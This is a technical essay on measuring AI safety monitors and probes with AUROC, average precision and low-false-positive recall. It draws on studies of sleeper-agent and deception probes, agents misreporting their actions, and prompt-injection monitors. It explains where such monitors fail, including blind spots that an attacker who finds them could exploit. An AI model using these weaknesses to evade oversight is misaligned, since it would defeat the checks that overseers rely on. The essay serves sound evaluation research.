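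How much this matters depends on how many requests the reviewers can read. If 20 of the company's 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers can read 50, the three monitors would find about 11, 14 and 16 of the harmful ones, which is a noticeable but not disastrous difference. The difference becomes disastrous when the company can flag only one in a thousand harmless requests.

When the spread is fixed at 1, AUROC determines the whole ROC curve, so an AUROC of 0.95 always comes with a recall of 50% at 1% FPR. Anyone who infers from a high AUROC that the top of the list is good relies on this assumption or a similar one. The simulation shows how badly that inference can fail, but not which spread is typical of real monitors. To find that out, researchers have to measure recall at low FPRs, as some do in experiments with probes.

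### A hundred harmful items in a million

Now suppose that the usual assumption holds, with a spread of 1, and that the monitor has an excellent AUROC of 0.99 ($\Delta = 3.29$). It screens a million items, of which 100 are harmful.

The 100 highest-ranked items include about 30 harmful ones and 70 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches about 58 harmful items and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one flagged item in 18 is harmful. To catch 90 harmful items, the company would have to accept about 22,000 false alarms. The average precision is about 0.25.

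These results are consistent with an AUROC of 0.99 and don't reflect a defect in the monitor. That score means that, on average, 1% of the harmless items rank above a harmful item, which is about 10,000 items here. A few badly ranked harmful items greatly raise this average, but even the median harmful item has about 500 harmless items above it. The prevalence formula expresses the same result in terms of precision.

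Even with the AUROC fixed at 0.99, the number of harmful items in the top 100 depends heavily on the spread. It is about one if the spread is 0.5, about 30 if it is 1, and about 72 if it is 2. An evaluator who knows only the AUROC and the prevalence can therefore tell very little about how many of the top 100 items are harmful.

The figure of 30 shouldn't be taken as a forecast either. It depends on the share of harmless items that score more than 3.8 standard deviations above their mean, which is about 7 in 100,000 under the normal curve. A test set of a few thousand negatives contains almost no items that far out, so it can't show whether the normal curve is accurate in that range. If even a small share of real traffic is harmless items that the monitor scores very high, such as discussions of the monitor itself, they could fill almost all of the top 100.

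*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for medical imaging, gives the example of a test that flags 10 of 11 positives and 100 of 10,100 negatives. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged, is 0.95, but its precision is only 0.09. In breast cancer screening, the guide notes, over 90% of the resulting biopsies would be unnecessary. For a detector that answers only yes or no, such as a language model asked for just a verdict on each request, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. The test's AUROC is therefore also 0.95, while its AP is 0.08.

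### Easy negatives

AUROC can also rise because of what the evaluators put in the test set. Suppose they pair some harmful requests with 100 harmless ones that resemble them, such as questions about how poisons work, and the monitor's AUROC is 0.80. They then add 900 requests for recipes and holiday plans, all of which score below every harmful request. Every new pair is in the right order, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{100 \times 0.80 + 900 \times 1}{1{,}000} = 0.98$$

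The monitor and the top of its list are the same as before. AP doesn't change, because no new item ranks above a positive. A reviewer finds the same number of harmful requests as before, however many requests they review.

However, padding also inflates recall at 1% FPR, because that rate allows one false positive with 100 negatives but ten with 1,000, all of them hard negatives. Recall at 1% FPR on the enlarged set therefore equals recall at 10% FPR on the original. If the scores of the hard negatives and the positives are normally distributed with equal spreads, recall at 1% FPR rises from about 13% to about 46%, so measuring only the low-FPR end of the ROC curve does not protect against padding.

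*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) describes adding easy cases as a possible way of "cheating", since a randomly chosen negative will then usually be easy. An evaluator can also do this unintentionally by sampling negatives from ordinary traffic, which are mostly easy. An AUROC of 0.98 may then be correct for that traffic, but it is a mistake to compare it with an AUROC of 0.80 from a harder test set, or to expect the monitor to do as well on questions about poisons.

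Padding also shrinks the differences between detectors. On the 100 hard negatives, a rival monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 is clearly worse than one with 0.80. On the enlarged set, their AUROCs are 0.97 and 0.98 if the easy negatives are just as easy for the rival. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives this kind of insensitivity as the reason people typically don't use AUROC for retrieval-like tasks, which have very many true negatives.

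AP handles this case well, though not perfectly. If there are 100 harmful requests, adding the easy negatives lowers prevalence from 50% to 9%, and the chance level of AP falls with it. A paper that reports AP as a multiple of chance would show a more than fivefold improvement, even though AP itself is unchanged. With real data, a few easy negatives would also score above some positives and lower AP slightly.

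Combining data from two sources can distort AUROC in either direction. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses normal curves to simulate pairs of datasets on which a detector has the same AUROC, then shifts all the scores in one dataset. The combined AUROC can be well above that of either dataset if the shifted one contains a larger share of the positives, or well below if it contains a smaller share.

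Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.80 on each of two sources of requests, with equal spreads, but scores everything from one source one standard deviation higher, perhaps because its prompts are longer. The combined AUROC is 0.91 if that source supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, but 0.60 if those percentages are swapped. In the first case, much of the score comes from the difference between the sources. AP and recall at 1% FPR would be distorted too, because the shift changes the order at the top of the list. Calculating the measures within each source avoids this distortion and would give an AUROC of 0.80 in both cases.

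### Harmful items at the bottom of the list

AP has been the more informative measure so far, but it is less informative when a few positives rank very low. Suppose again that 100 items in a million are harmful, and that the monitor ranks 90 of them in the first 90 places and the other ten in the last ten.

The 90 positives at the top outrank every negative and the ten at the bottom outrank none, so AUROC is 0.90. AP is 0.900, because each of the 90 contributes a precision of 1 and the other ten contribute about 0.0001 each. Now move those ten up:

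| Ranks of the last ten positives | AUROC | AP | Found by reading 1,000 | Found by reading 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,991 to 1,000,000 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 90 | 90 |
| 9,991 to 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.901 | 90 | 100 |
| 991 to 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.910 | 100 | 100 |

Moving the ten items from the bottom to about rank 10,000 takes them past 99% of the harmless items. AUROC rises by almost 0.1, but AP rises by only 0.001, a change few people would notice in a table of results. A reviewer who reads 1,000 items misses all ten either way, so the tiny change in AP is about right for that reviewer. But a company might use a cheap monitor to pass the top 1% of items to a slower, more accurate one. For this company, the move means that the second monitor receives the ten items and might catch them, when otherwise all ten would certainly be missed.

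For the reviewer with a budget of 1,000 items, the useful move is the next one, from about rank 10,000 to just inside the first 1,000. It raises AUROC by 0.0009 and AP by 0.009. The move that makes no difference to this reviewer raises AUROC about a hundred times as much. AP rises more for the useful move, but 0.009 is a small increase for finding every harmful item instead of nine in ten.

This ranking needs two kinds of positive, those the monitor detects and those it doesn't, so a single normal curve for the positives can't represent it. Experiments would have to show whether real monitors have such a blind spot. If they do, the number of test items in it may be a poor measure of the danger. Ten harmful requests that rank last for unrelated reasons are ten misses, but if all ten are in a language the monitor handles badly, anyone who discovers this can send more. Neither AUROC nor AP can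 distinguish these two situations. An AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show that there is a blind spot either, since a monitor that ranks every positive below a tenth of the negatives and above the rest also scores 0.90. An evaluator has to look at the lowest-ranked positives and see what they have in common.

### One detector, two test sets

AP also changes with prevalence, as the formula for precision implies, and the change can be large. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a detector that sorts cases into ten score bins and apply it to two groups. Both groups have the same 100 positives, and their negatives are spread over the bins in the same proportions, but one has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900.

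| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| AP | 0.918 | 0.463 |
| Positives flagged in the top three bins | 68 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Negatives flagged in the top three bins | 4 of 100 | 76 of 1,900 |
| Precision in the top three bins | 94.4% | 47.2% |

A rise in AP between two versions of a benchmark may therefore mean only that the newer one contains more positives.

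This example fixes the share of negatives in each bin. Copying the negatives, as Su and colleagues did with the prostate cancer markers, also lowers prevalence, but it has its own flaw. In one scenario in their guide to metrics, Baygin and colleagues draw 100 positives and 100 negatives from normal distributions with equal spreads and a $\Delta$ of 1.5, then include each negative 99 times to lower prevalence to 1%. AUROC stays at 0.866, while AP falls from 0.884 to 0.354.

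Computed directly from the curves, without sampling, AUROC is 0.856 and AP at 1% prevalence is only about 0.12. The gap between 0.354 and 0.12 is due partly to chance in the draw and partly to copying. If a positive outranks all 100 original negatives, the precision at its rank stays at 1 however often those negatives are copied. Among 9,900 fresh negatives, a few would score higher than any of the original 100 and lower that precision. Copying tends to make the top of the list look better than it would be in use, and the error grows as the number of original negatives falls.

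*Metrics Reloaded* also gives an example where AUROC is 0.95 but AP is 0.32. Maier-Hein and colleagues explain that AUROC is insensitive to precision when the classes are imbalanced, whereas a high AP ensures high precision. But a wide gap between the two measures can have different causes. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal curves with equal spreads, these values occur at a prevalence of about 0.6%. In that case the detector is respectable, and AP is low because harm is rare. If the positives have half the spread of the negatives, the same values occur at a prevalence of about 3.5%, and AP is low because the detector ranks poorly at the top of the list. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs the prevalence and the recall at a low FPR.

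One argument for preferring AUROC is that it changes little with prevalence. In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) simulated 156 datasets with varying prevalence, keeping the sample size and the relationships between variables constant. Li scored five kinds of model and a random guesser with 18 measures, and AUROC varied least, both in the values it gave each model and in how it ranked them. Li argues that a measure that changes with prevalence partly reflects the data rather than the model's performance.

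Because AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, it is useful for comparing results from test sets with different prevalence, and Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. Li's study doesn't compare it directly with AP, which isn't among the study's 18 measures. Someone staffing a review queue, however, needs to know how many of the flagged items will be harmless. That number changes with prevalence, and an AUROC of 0.934 in both columns doesn't show the change. McDermott and colleagues still reject the general claim that AP is the better measure whenever positives are rare, and the ten positives at the bottom of the list are a counterexample to it.

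### Which measure reveals which fault

In the table, "hidden" means the measure stays high or barely moves despite the fault, and "revealed" means it is low or changes clearly. AP counts as revealing a prevalence problem only if the evaluator calculates it at the prevalence expected in use.

| Fault | AUROC | AP | Recall at a fixed FPR | Items flagged or read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak top of the list (spread 0.5 instead of 2) | Hidden: 0.95 for both | Revealed: 0.21 against 0.77 at 2% prevalence | Revealed: 16% against 75% at 1% FPR | Revealed: 11 against 16 of 20 found by reading 50 of 1,000 |
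| False alarms swamp rare harm | Hidden: 0.99 | Revealed: 0.25 | Hidden: 58% at 0.1% FPR, with no sign of the 1,000 false alarms | Revealed: 30 harmful items in the top 100 |
| Easy negatives pad the test set | Inflated: 0.80 becomes 0.98 | Not inflated | Inflated: 13% becomes 46% at 1% FPR | Not inflated |
| Ten of 100 positives at the bottom instead of near rank 10,000 | Revealed: 0.90 against 0.999 | Hidden: 0.900 against 0.901 | Revealed: 90% against 100% at 1% FPR | Hidden at a budget of 1,000, revealed at 10,000 |
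| Positives rarer in use than in the test set | Hidden: 0.934 for both | Revealed: 0.918 against 0.463 | Hidden: 68% at 4% FPR for both | Revealed: precision of 94% against 47% |

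## Experiments with probes and monitors scored by AUROC

In simulations, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can have a recall of either 16% or 75% at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), depending on how widely the positives' scores spread. Several recent studies of safety monitors report both AUROC and recall at 1% FPR for the same detector, so their results show how real scores behave.

In privacy research, a membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that average measures make such attacks look stronger than they are. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that an attack can have high average accuracy and still fail to identify any training record at a realistic threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommended measuring recall at FPRs below 0.1%, and they designed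 an attack for that range.

Some of the best-known early results on safety probes were reported as AUROCs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers probed models that the company had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. Their probes predicted this misbehaviour with AUROCs above 99%.

### How much recall an AUROC guarantees

A high AUROC does guarantee some recall at a low FPR, but less than most readers would expect. AUROC equals one minus the mean, over all positives, of the share of negatives that rank above each one. Any positive that a detector misses at 1% FPR has more than 1% of the negatives above it. The missed positives therefore lower AUROC by at least their share of all positives times the FPR. Rearranged, this gives

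$$\text{Recall} \geq 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Where the right-hand side is negative, the guarantee is zero. The table compares this guarantee with the recall from the usual simulation, in which the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spreads.

| AUROC | Guaranteed recall at 1% FPR | Guaranteed recall at 5% FPR | Equal spreads, 1% FPR | Equal spreads, 5% FPR |
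|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.98 | 0 | 60% | 72% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 98% | 99.7% |

With any AUROC below 0.99, recall at 1% FPR can be zero. The columns for equal spreads give only a rough idea of typical recall, but they help in judging whether a measured recall is surprisingly low.

Both comparisons require AUROC and recall to use the same negatives and count the same things. Several published pairs don't meet this condition.

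### Deception probes and their negatives

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The paper then tests the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the evaluation datasets, and the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate.

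The two results use different negatives. The AUROCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones on the evaluation datasets, while the 1% FPR is the share of responses flagged in ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The recall figures therefore don't show how many honest responses in the insider-trading scenario, for example, would score above the threshold, and the share could be large. If the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spreads, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 has a recall of 56% at 1% FPR, and it has to flag about 20% of the negatives to catch 95% of the positives.

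The right set of negatives depends on how the probe is used. A company that runs it on all traffic will get most of its false alarms from ordinary chat, so it should set the threshold on chat. An investigator who reads only transcripts in which a model had something to gain by lying needs the FPR on honest responses in those situations. Unrelated chat is probably the easier set, and the simulations showed how much recall at a fixed FPR can rise when the negatives are easy. Despite the high figures, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judge current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

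Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, closely followed the same method with two Qwen3 models. They trained on 306 pairs in which the assistant's words were identical but the user asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. They set the 1% FPR threshold on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. They chose the model layer and the wording of the instructions by performance on the evaluation datasets, which tends to make results on those datasets better than on new data.

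Their main test uses false answers that the models already give, rather than lies constructed for an experiment. Chinese developers train these models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and the models often answer questions about them falsely. For each lie detector, Casademunt and colleagues report how many untruthful and how many truthful answers it labelled deceptive, so readers can see the false alarms on closely matched negatives. On Qwen3-32B, the probe did worse than asking the model to classify its own answer. On the smaller model, the two methods did about equally well.

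### A steep rise between 1% and 5%

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents under pressure to misreport what they did in everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting email. The pressure could come from an empty attachment or a notice from a supposed superior. A language model judged each report by comparing it with the record of the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations to detect the misleading reports. There were probes for falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation, and a combined detector raised an alarm if any of them did.

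| | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 2% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 0.979 | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Combined detector | 0.943 | 7 of 39 (17.9%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

If the positive and negative scores had equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean a recall of about 71% at 1% FPR, nearly four times what the falsification probe achieved. The probe's recall rises to 100% at 5% FPR. The simulated monitor whose positives had half the spread of the negatives behaved similarly. The probe gives nearly all the false reports fairly high scores, but it scores a few honest passages even higher.

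Recall here is calculated on whole trajectories (complete runs of an agent on a task) and the FPR on single turns, so the comparison is not exact. A trajectory has 16 turns on average, and each turn is another chance of a false alarm, so the share of honest trajectories flagged may well exceed 1%. If the AUROC was also calculated on trajectories, the guarantee above limits that share. The probe missed 30 of 37 false reports at the strictest threshold, so for the AUROC to be 0.979, at most 2.6% of the 295 negative trajectories, or seven, can have scored above that threshold.

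A few highly ranked negatives can therefore account for the whole difference between an excellent AUROC and a poor recall. This also makes recall sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge missed a lie in three or four of those trajectories, the probe ranked them correctly, and its true recall at 1% FPR is higher than 18.9%. The same errors would hardly change AUROC.

### Reasoning before the verdict

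Chegini and colleagues tested whether language models detect unsafe text and hallucinations better when they reason before answering. Hallucinations here are claims in an answer that its source document doesn't support. They used the probability the model gave to the verdict "unsafe" or "fail" as the score. The negatives were the safe texts and faithful answers in the same benchmarks, so AUROC and recall here use the same negatives.

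Their headline result concerns a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to classify safety. Reasoning raised its average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 76.9% to 80.6%, while its recall at 1% FPR fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. They emphasise this contrast between accuracy and recall, but they also report that AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.855.

For anyone who needs a low FPR, AUROC therefore ranked the two versions of this classifier correctly and accuracy did not. Accuracy depends on where the default threshold of 0.5 falls among the classifier's scores. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, reasoning raised accuracy from 67% to 81% although AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.921, so the gain probably came from a better-placed threshold. Even so, a drop of 0.03 in AUROC is too small to suggest that the classifier has lost two thirds of its recall. On one of the nine benchmarks, response safety in the WildGuard dataset,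 AUROC even rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.826, while recall at 1% FPR fell from 21.2% to 6.1%.

| Detector and task | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR without | Recall at 1% FPR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 0.884 | 0.855 | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 0.872 | 0.858 | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 0.879 | 0.882 | 36.1% | 24.1% |
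| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 0.843 | 0.876 | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), hallucination | 0.888 | 0.917 | 51.3% | 35.0% |

In hallucination detection the two measures often point in opposite directions. Of the ten detectors that Chegini and colleagues tested on this task, reasoning raised the average AUROC of seven and lowered the average recall at 1% FPR of all ten. (One of the seven is Lynx-70B, whose AUROC and recall figures on one dataset are identical to those of the smaller Lynx-8B. This looks like a copying error, and Lynx-8B is the safer example.)

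The ROC curves for Lynx-8B with and without reasoning cross. Recall is higher without reasoning at FPRs of 1% and 3%, and higher with it at 5% and 15%. At 15%, recall is 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. AUROC gives much more weight to the wide range of FPRs where reasoning helps than to the narrow range where it hurts. A company that can tolerate an FPR of 15% should turn reasoning on, and it would make the same choice if it relied on AUROC.

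Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability of "unsafe". In one example, the probability for a harmless prompt rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average over all false positives rises in a similar way, but some of this rise comes from how they selected the cases, since a false positive is by definition a harmless item that finishes above 50%. The fact that many finish close to certainty is stronger evidence of overconfidence.

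AUROC and recall at 1% FPR depend only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores don't lower either metric by themselves. Recall falls because some harmless items rank at the very top, among or above the harmful ones. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous and contrasting prompts that are dangerous, the fine-tuned classifier's recall at 1% FPR fell from 78.2% to zero with reasoning, while its AUROC was still 0.894.

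The effect isn't universal. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, reasoning raised the recall of QwQ-32B at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model's FPR at the default threshold was only 2.4%, so there were few confident errors to limit recall. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%.

Recall at a low FPR also depends on how a model expresses its score. When Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, without reasoning, average recall at 1% FPR on the safety benchmarks was 10.0%. Token probabilities from the same prompts gave 30.6%, although the two kinds of score ranked the items similarly (average rank correlation 0.86). Models tend to state only a few distinct numbers, and if more than 1% of the harmless items share the highest one, no threshold can flag anything and stay within 1%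 FPR.

### Thresholds fixed before the test

In these experiments the researchers usually know the labels of the negatives on which they measure the FPR, but an operator has to choose a threshold in advance and hope that it works on new data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors with thresholds chosen in advance in four settings. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data, high enough to give 95% confidence that the FPR would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%, and left it unchanged for the test.

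Each setting compares a monitor that sees only text and other visible information, one that reads the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The table gives results for the joint monitors, and the brackets show the FPR that each threshold actually produced on the test data.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
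| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR | Whether a Llama model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

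Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. Gao doesn't present 80% as a universal standard, and another operator might accept a lower recall.

The bracketed figures suggest that the rankings for the high-stakes inputs and the refusals are better at the top than the usual equal-spread model predicts, although the results look like further cases of a high AUROC with a weak top of the list. On the high-stakes inputs, the threshold for a 5% budget flagged only 0.7% of the negatives. At that FPR, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch about 48% of the positives if the spreads were equal, but this one caught 64%. The refusal monitor caught 72% at an FPR of 2.4%, compared with about 57% under equal spreads.

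Much of the missing recall on the high-stakes inputs comes from a cautious threshold. With only 69 negatives for calibration, Gao had to set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate at the highest score among them. Caution explains less of the shortfall on refusals. When Gao tried a looser threshold there, aiming for 5% without guaranteeing it, the activation monitor's recall rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%. In the browser setting, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 but raised no alarms, because 23 calibration negatives were too few to certify a threshold at either false-positive limit.

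### None of 38

The most extreme results in Gao's audit come from AgentDojo, a test environment in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. The agent, a small Qwen model, attempted each case ten times. One monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. At the threshold for a 10% budget it detected four.

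These figures describe different rankings. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection count is by case, with each case given the highest score among its relevant attempts. Gao warns against pairing the two and leaves this monitor out of a chart that plots AUROC against recall, although the figures appear side by side in the abstract. Gao also calculated AUROC by case for the main activation monitor, which reads only the last token of the request. It was 0.803, and the monitor detected two of 38 cases at the 5% budget.

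An AUROC of 0.80 gives no reason to expect high recall at a low FPR, so the AgentDojo result is only weak evidence that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still rank no positives at the top of the list. The result does show that an AUROC measured on attempts can badly mislead an operator who counts alarms by case.

It also shows a threshold failing on new data. At the 10% budget, the main activation monitor detected 20 of 38 cases but raised false alarms on 14 of 75, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that this many false alarms would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. Ranking metrics computed on the test set cannot reveal this kind of failure.

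The audit has clear limits. It is the work of one author, and the AgentDojo test had 38 positives, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The analyses of high-stakes inputs and refusals are retrospective, since Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks. Of the 969 requests in the refusal test, 207 also appear in the official training data, but removing them makes little difference. On the remaining 762, the joint monitor has an AUROC of 0.943 and recalls of 70.7% and 77.4%. Gao also says that the four settings are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail.

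### Choosing between detectors by AUROC

Gao's results on the high-stakes inputs show that a small difference in AUROC can matter. The text monitor had an AUROC of 0.940 and the joint monitor 0.957. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 37.7% of the positives and the joint monitor 64.2%. The joint monitor also flagged more of the negatives, but only 0.7% compared with 0.3%. The better monitor did have the higher AUROC, but a reader might reasonably have dismissed a difference of 0.017 as too small to justify reading activations.

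Gao also ran an experiment in which the worse detector had the higher AUROC. Gao trained the refusal monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but it raised recall at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1% and lowered the FPR from 8.7% to 6.7%.

This run was exploratory because Gao had already inspected the test results. Training a version for the 5% budget failed, lowering recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that the two measures can give conflicting results for real monitors, but not that training on partial AUROC generally helps.

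In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) give a broader view of how often AUROC and recall at 1% FPR agree. They trained many kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonesty from as few as one positive example. They tested whether adding hundreds or thousands of negatives works better than keeping the two classes balanced. They measured both metrics on balanced test sets and averaged the effect of the added negatives over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

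With one to ten positives, adding negatives improved both AUROC and recall on the kind of data the probes had trained on. On spam emails, AUROC rose by 0.045 and recall by 9.3 percentage points. On dishonesty, AUROC rose more, by 0.055, but recall rose by only 3.4 points. When the probes trained on emails were tested on detecting spam in text messages, AUROC rose by 0.012 while recall fell by 3.1 points. These differences are small, but a researcher who looked only at AUROC would conclude that extra negatives help on unfamiliar data, even though they slightly reduced recall under a strict limit on false alarms.

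### AUROC as a test for a signal

Much research on probes tests whether a model's activations carry any readable trace of deception or of an intention to refuse, which is a more basic question than where to set an alarm threshold. AUROC suits this question well because it needs no threshold and its chance level is fixed. It also makes good use of small samples. With 37 positives and 295 negatives, AUROC uses all 10,915 positive-negative pairs, whereas a threshold at 1% FPR depends on the scores of the few highest-scoring negatives.

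Recall at a low FPR can fail to reveal a clear signal. The fine-tuned classifier that reasoned about XSTest had a recall of zero at 1% FPR and 2.6% at 5%, which is what a random ranking might produce. Yet its AUROC was 0.894, which means it usually ranked a dangerous prompt above a harmless one. A researcher who relied on recall alone might have abandoned a detector that only needed to order its most confident verdicts better.

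Gao's audit allows for this use of AUROC. Good ranking on new data is enough to support the claim that a probe can read some property from the activations. To claim that the activations add useful information, a researcher must also show an improvement over a competent monitor that sees the same text. Only the claim that a monitor works as an alarm requires a threshold fixed in advance and measured error rates. Zhang and colleagues interpret their falsification probe similarly. They take its performance as a sign that the activations contain something associated with false reports, and add that high AUROC doesn't ensure high sensitivity when false alarms must be rare.

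Comparing a probe with a text monitor shows whether the wording of the input is enough to score well. On the high-stakes inputs, a monitor that used only the wording reached an AUROC of 0.940, so the activation monitor's 0.945 is hardly evidence of anything hidden inside the model. In Gao's preliminary check on the AgentDojo training data, the text monitor scored 0.902 and the activation monitor 0.892. Gao adds that activations can't in principle contain more information about the outcome than the complete input, because a fixed model computes them from that input. A probe's AUROC measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations.

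A probe may also detect something narrower than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies of lie detectors, *Liars' Bench* and its follow-up *Beyond Liars' Bench*, which found that performance varies with the setting and the type of lie. A high AUROC on one dataset therefore supports a claim only about the kind of lie in that dataset. Testing a probe on a different kind is more informative. For example, Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on instructions to give accurate or false information, and those probes could also classify censored answers about Chinese politics.

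A poor AUROC doesn't prove that there is no signal. If a detector ranks half the positives above every negative and the other half below every negative, its AUROC is 0.5, but its recall at 1% FPR is 50%. The results of Chegini and colleagues include a mild example. On DROP, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, Lynx-8B without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.365, well below chance, but its recall at 1% FPR was 4.0%, four times the chance level. With reasoning, its AUROC rose to 0.672, while its recall at 1% FPR fell slightly to 3.0%.

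## Experiments with filters, content classifiers and review queues scored by average precision

Research groups that build filters and review queues often report average precision (AP), or the AUPRC it estimates, instead of AUROC. Many follow the common advice that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. Filters are an extreme case because a training set may contain a few dozen harmful documents among tens of thousands.

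### Where the advice comes from

One source of the advice is a 2015 *PLOS ONE* paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. They argued that an ROC plot can look deceptively good when negatives far outnumber positives, and that a precision-recall plot is more informative. In machine learning, the advice circulates as a comparison of the areas under the two plots, although the paper's title compares the plots themselves.

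McDermott and colleagues investigated how that second version had spread. They searched the literature by hand, then used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million arXiv papers. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim, so fewer than a third cited a paper that does.

The most common mistake was to cite Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper on how the ROC and precision-recall curves are related for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure on imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues counted 144 such citations. Davis and Goadrich do argue that the curve itself may be more informative on such data, but they don't make that claim about the area. The distinction matters because a reader can find the threshold they intend to use on a curve, while the area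 averages over all thresholds.

These counts show careless citation, which doesn't make the claim false. McDermott and colleagues also reject a common argument for it, that AUROC values look misleadingly high when positives are rare. They reply that when researchers compare two models, it matters which value is higher, not how high it is. That is right for comparisons, but a company may also have to decide whether the better of two monitors is good enough to install, and then a misleadingly high value is a problem.

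### A group with few positives

McDermott and colleagues also object to AUPRC on grounds of fairness. Suppose a monitor reads requests in two languages, and 5% of the requests in one are harmful but only 1% in the other. Correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking usually raises AUPRC most, and most requests near the top will be in the language with the 5% rate. An engineer who uses AUPRC to choose between versions of the monitor will therefore tend to choose the ones that improve on that language.

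They prove this for a limiting case, assuming that scores for the group with fewer positives are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual share of positives. As the share of positives in this group falls towards zero, the probability that the most valuable correction involves two items from the other group approaches 1.

The published proof relies on the theorem about corrections, which fails for some rankings, but its conclusion holds without that theorem. In a test set of fixed size, a group whose prevalence approaches zero will eventually contain no positives. Calibration also pushes the group's scores towards zero, so they fall below the other group's scores if those don't change. Every remaining mistake is then in the other group, so the most valuable correction must be there too, under both AUPRC and AUROC. The conclusion is therefore true but doesn't distinguish the two measures.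 The experiments are better evidence because both groups in them still have positives.

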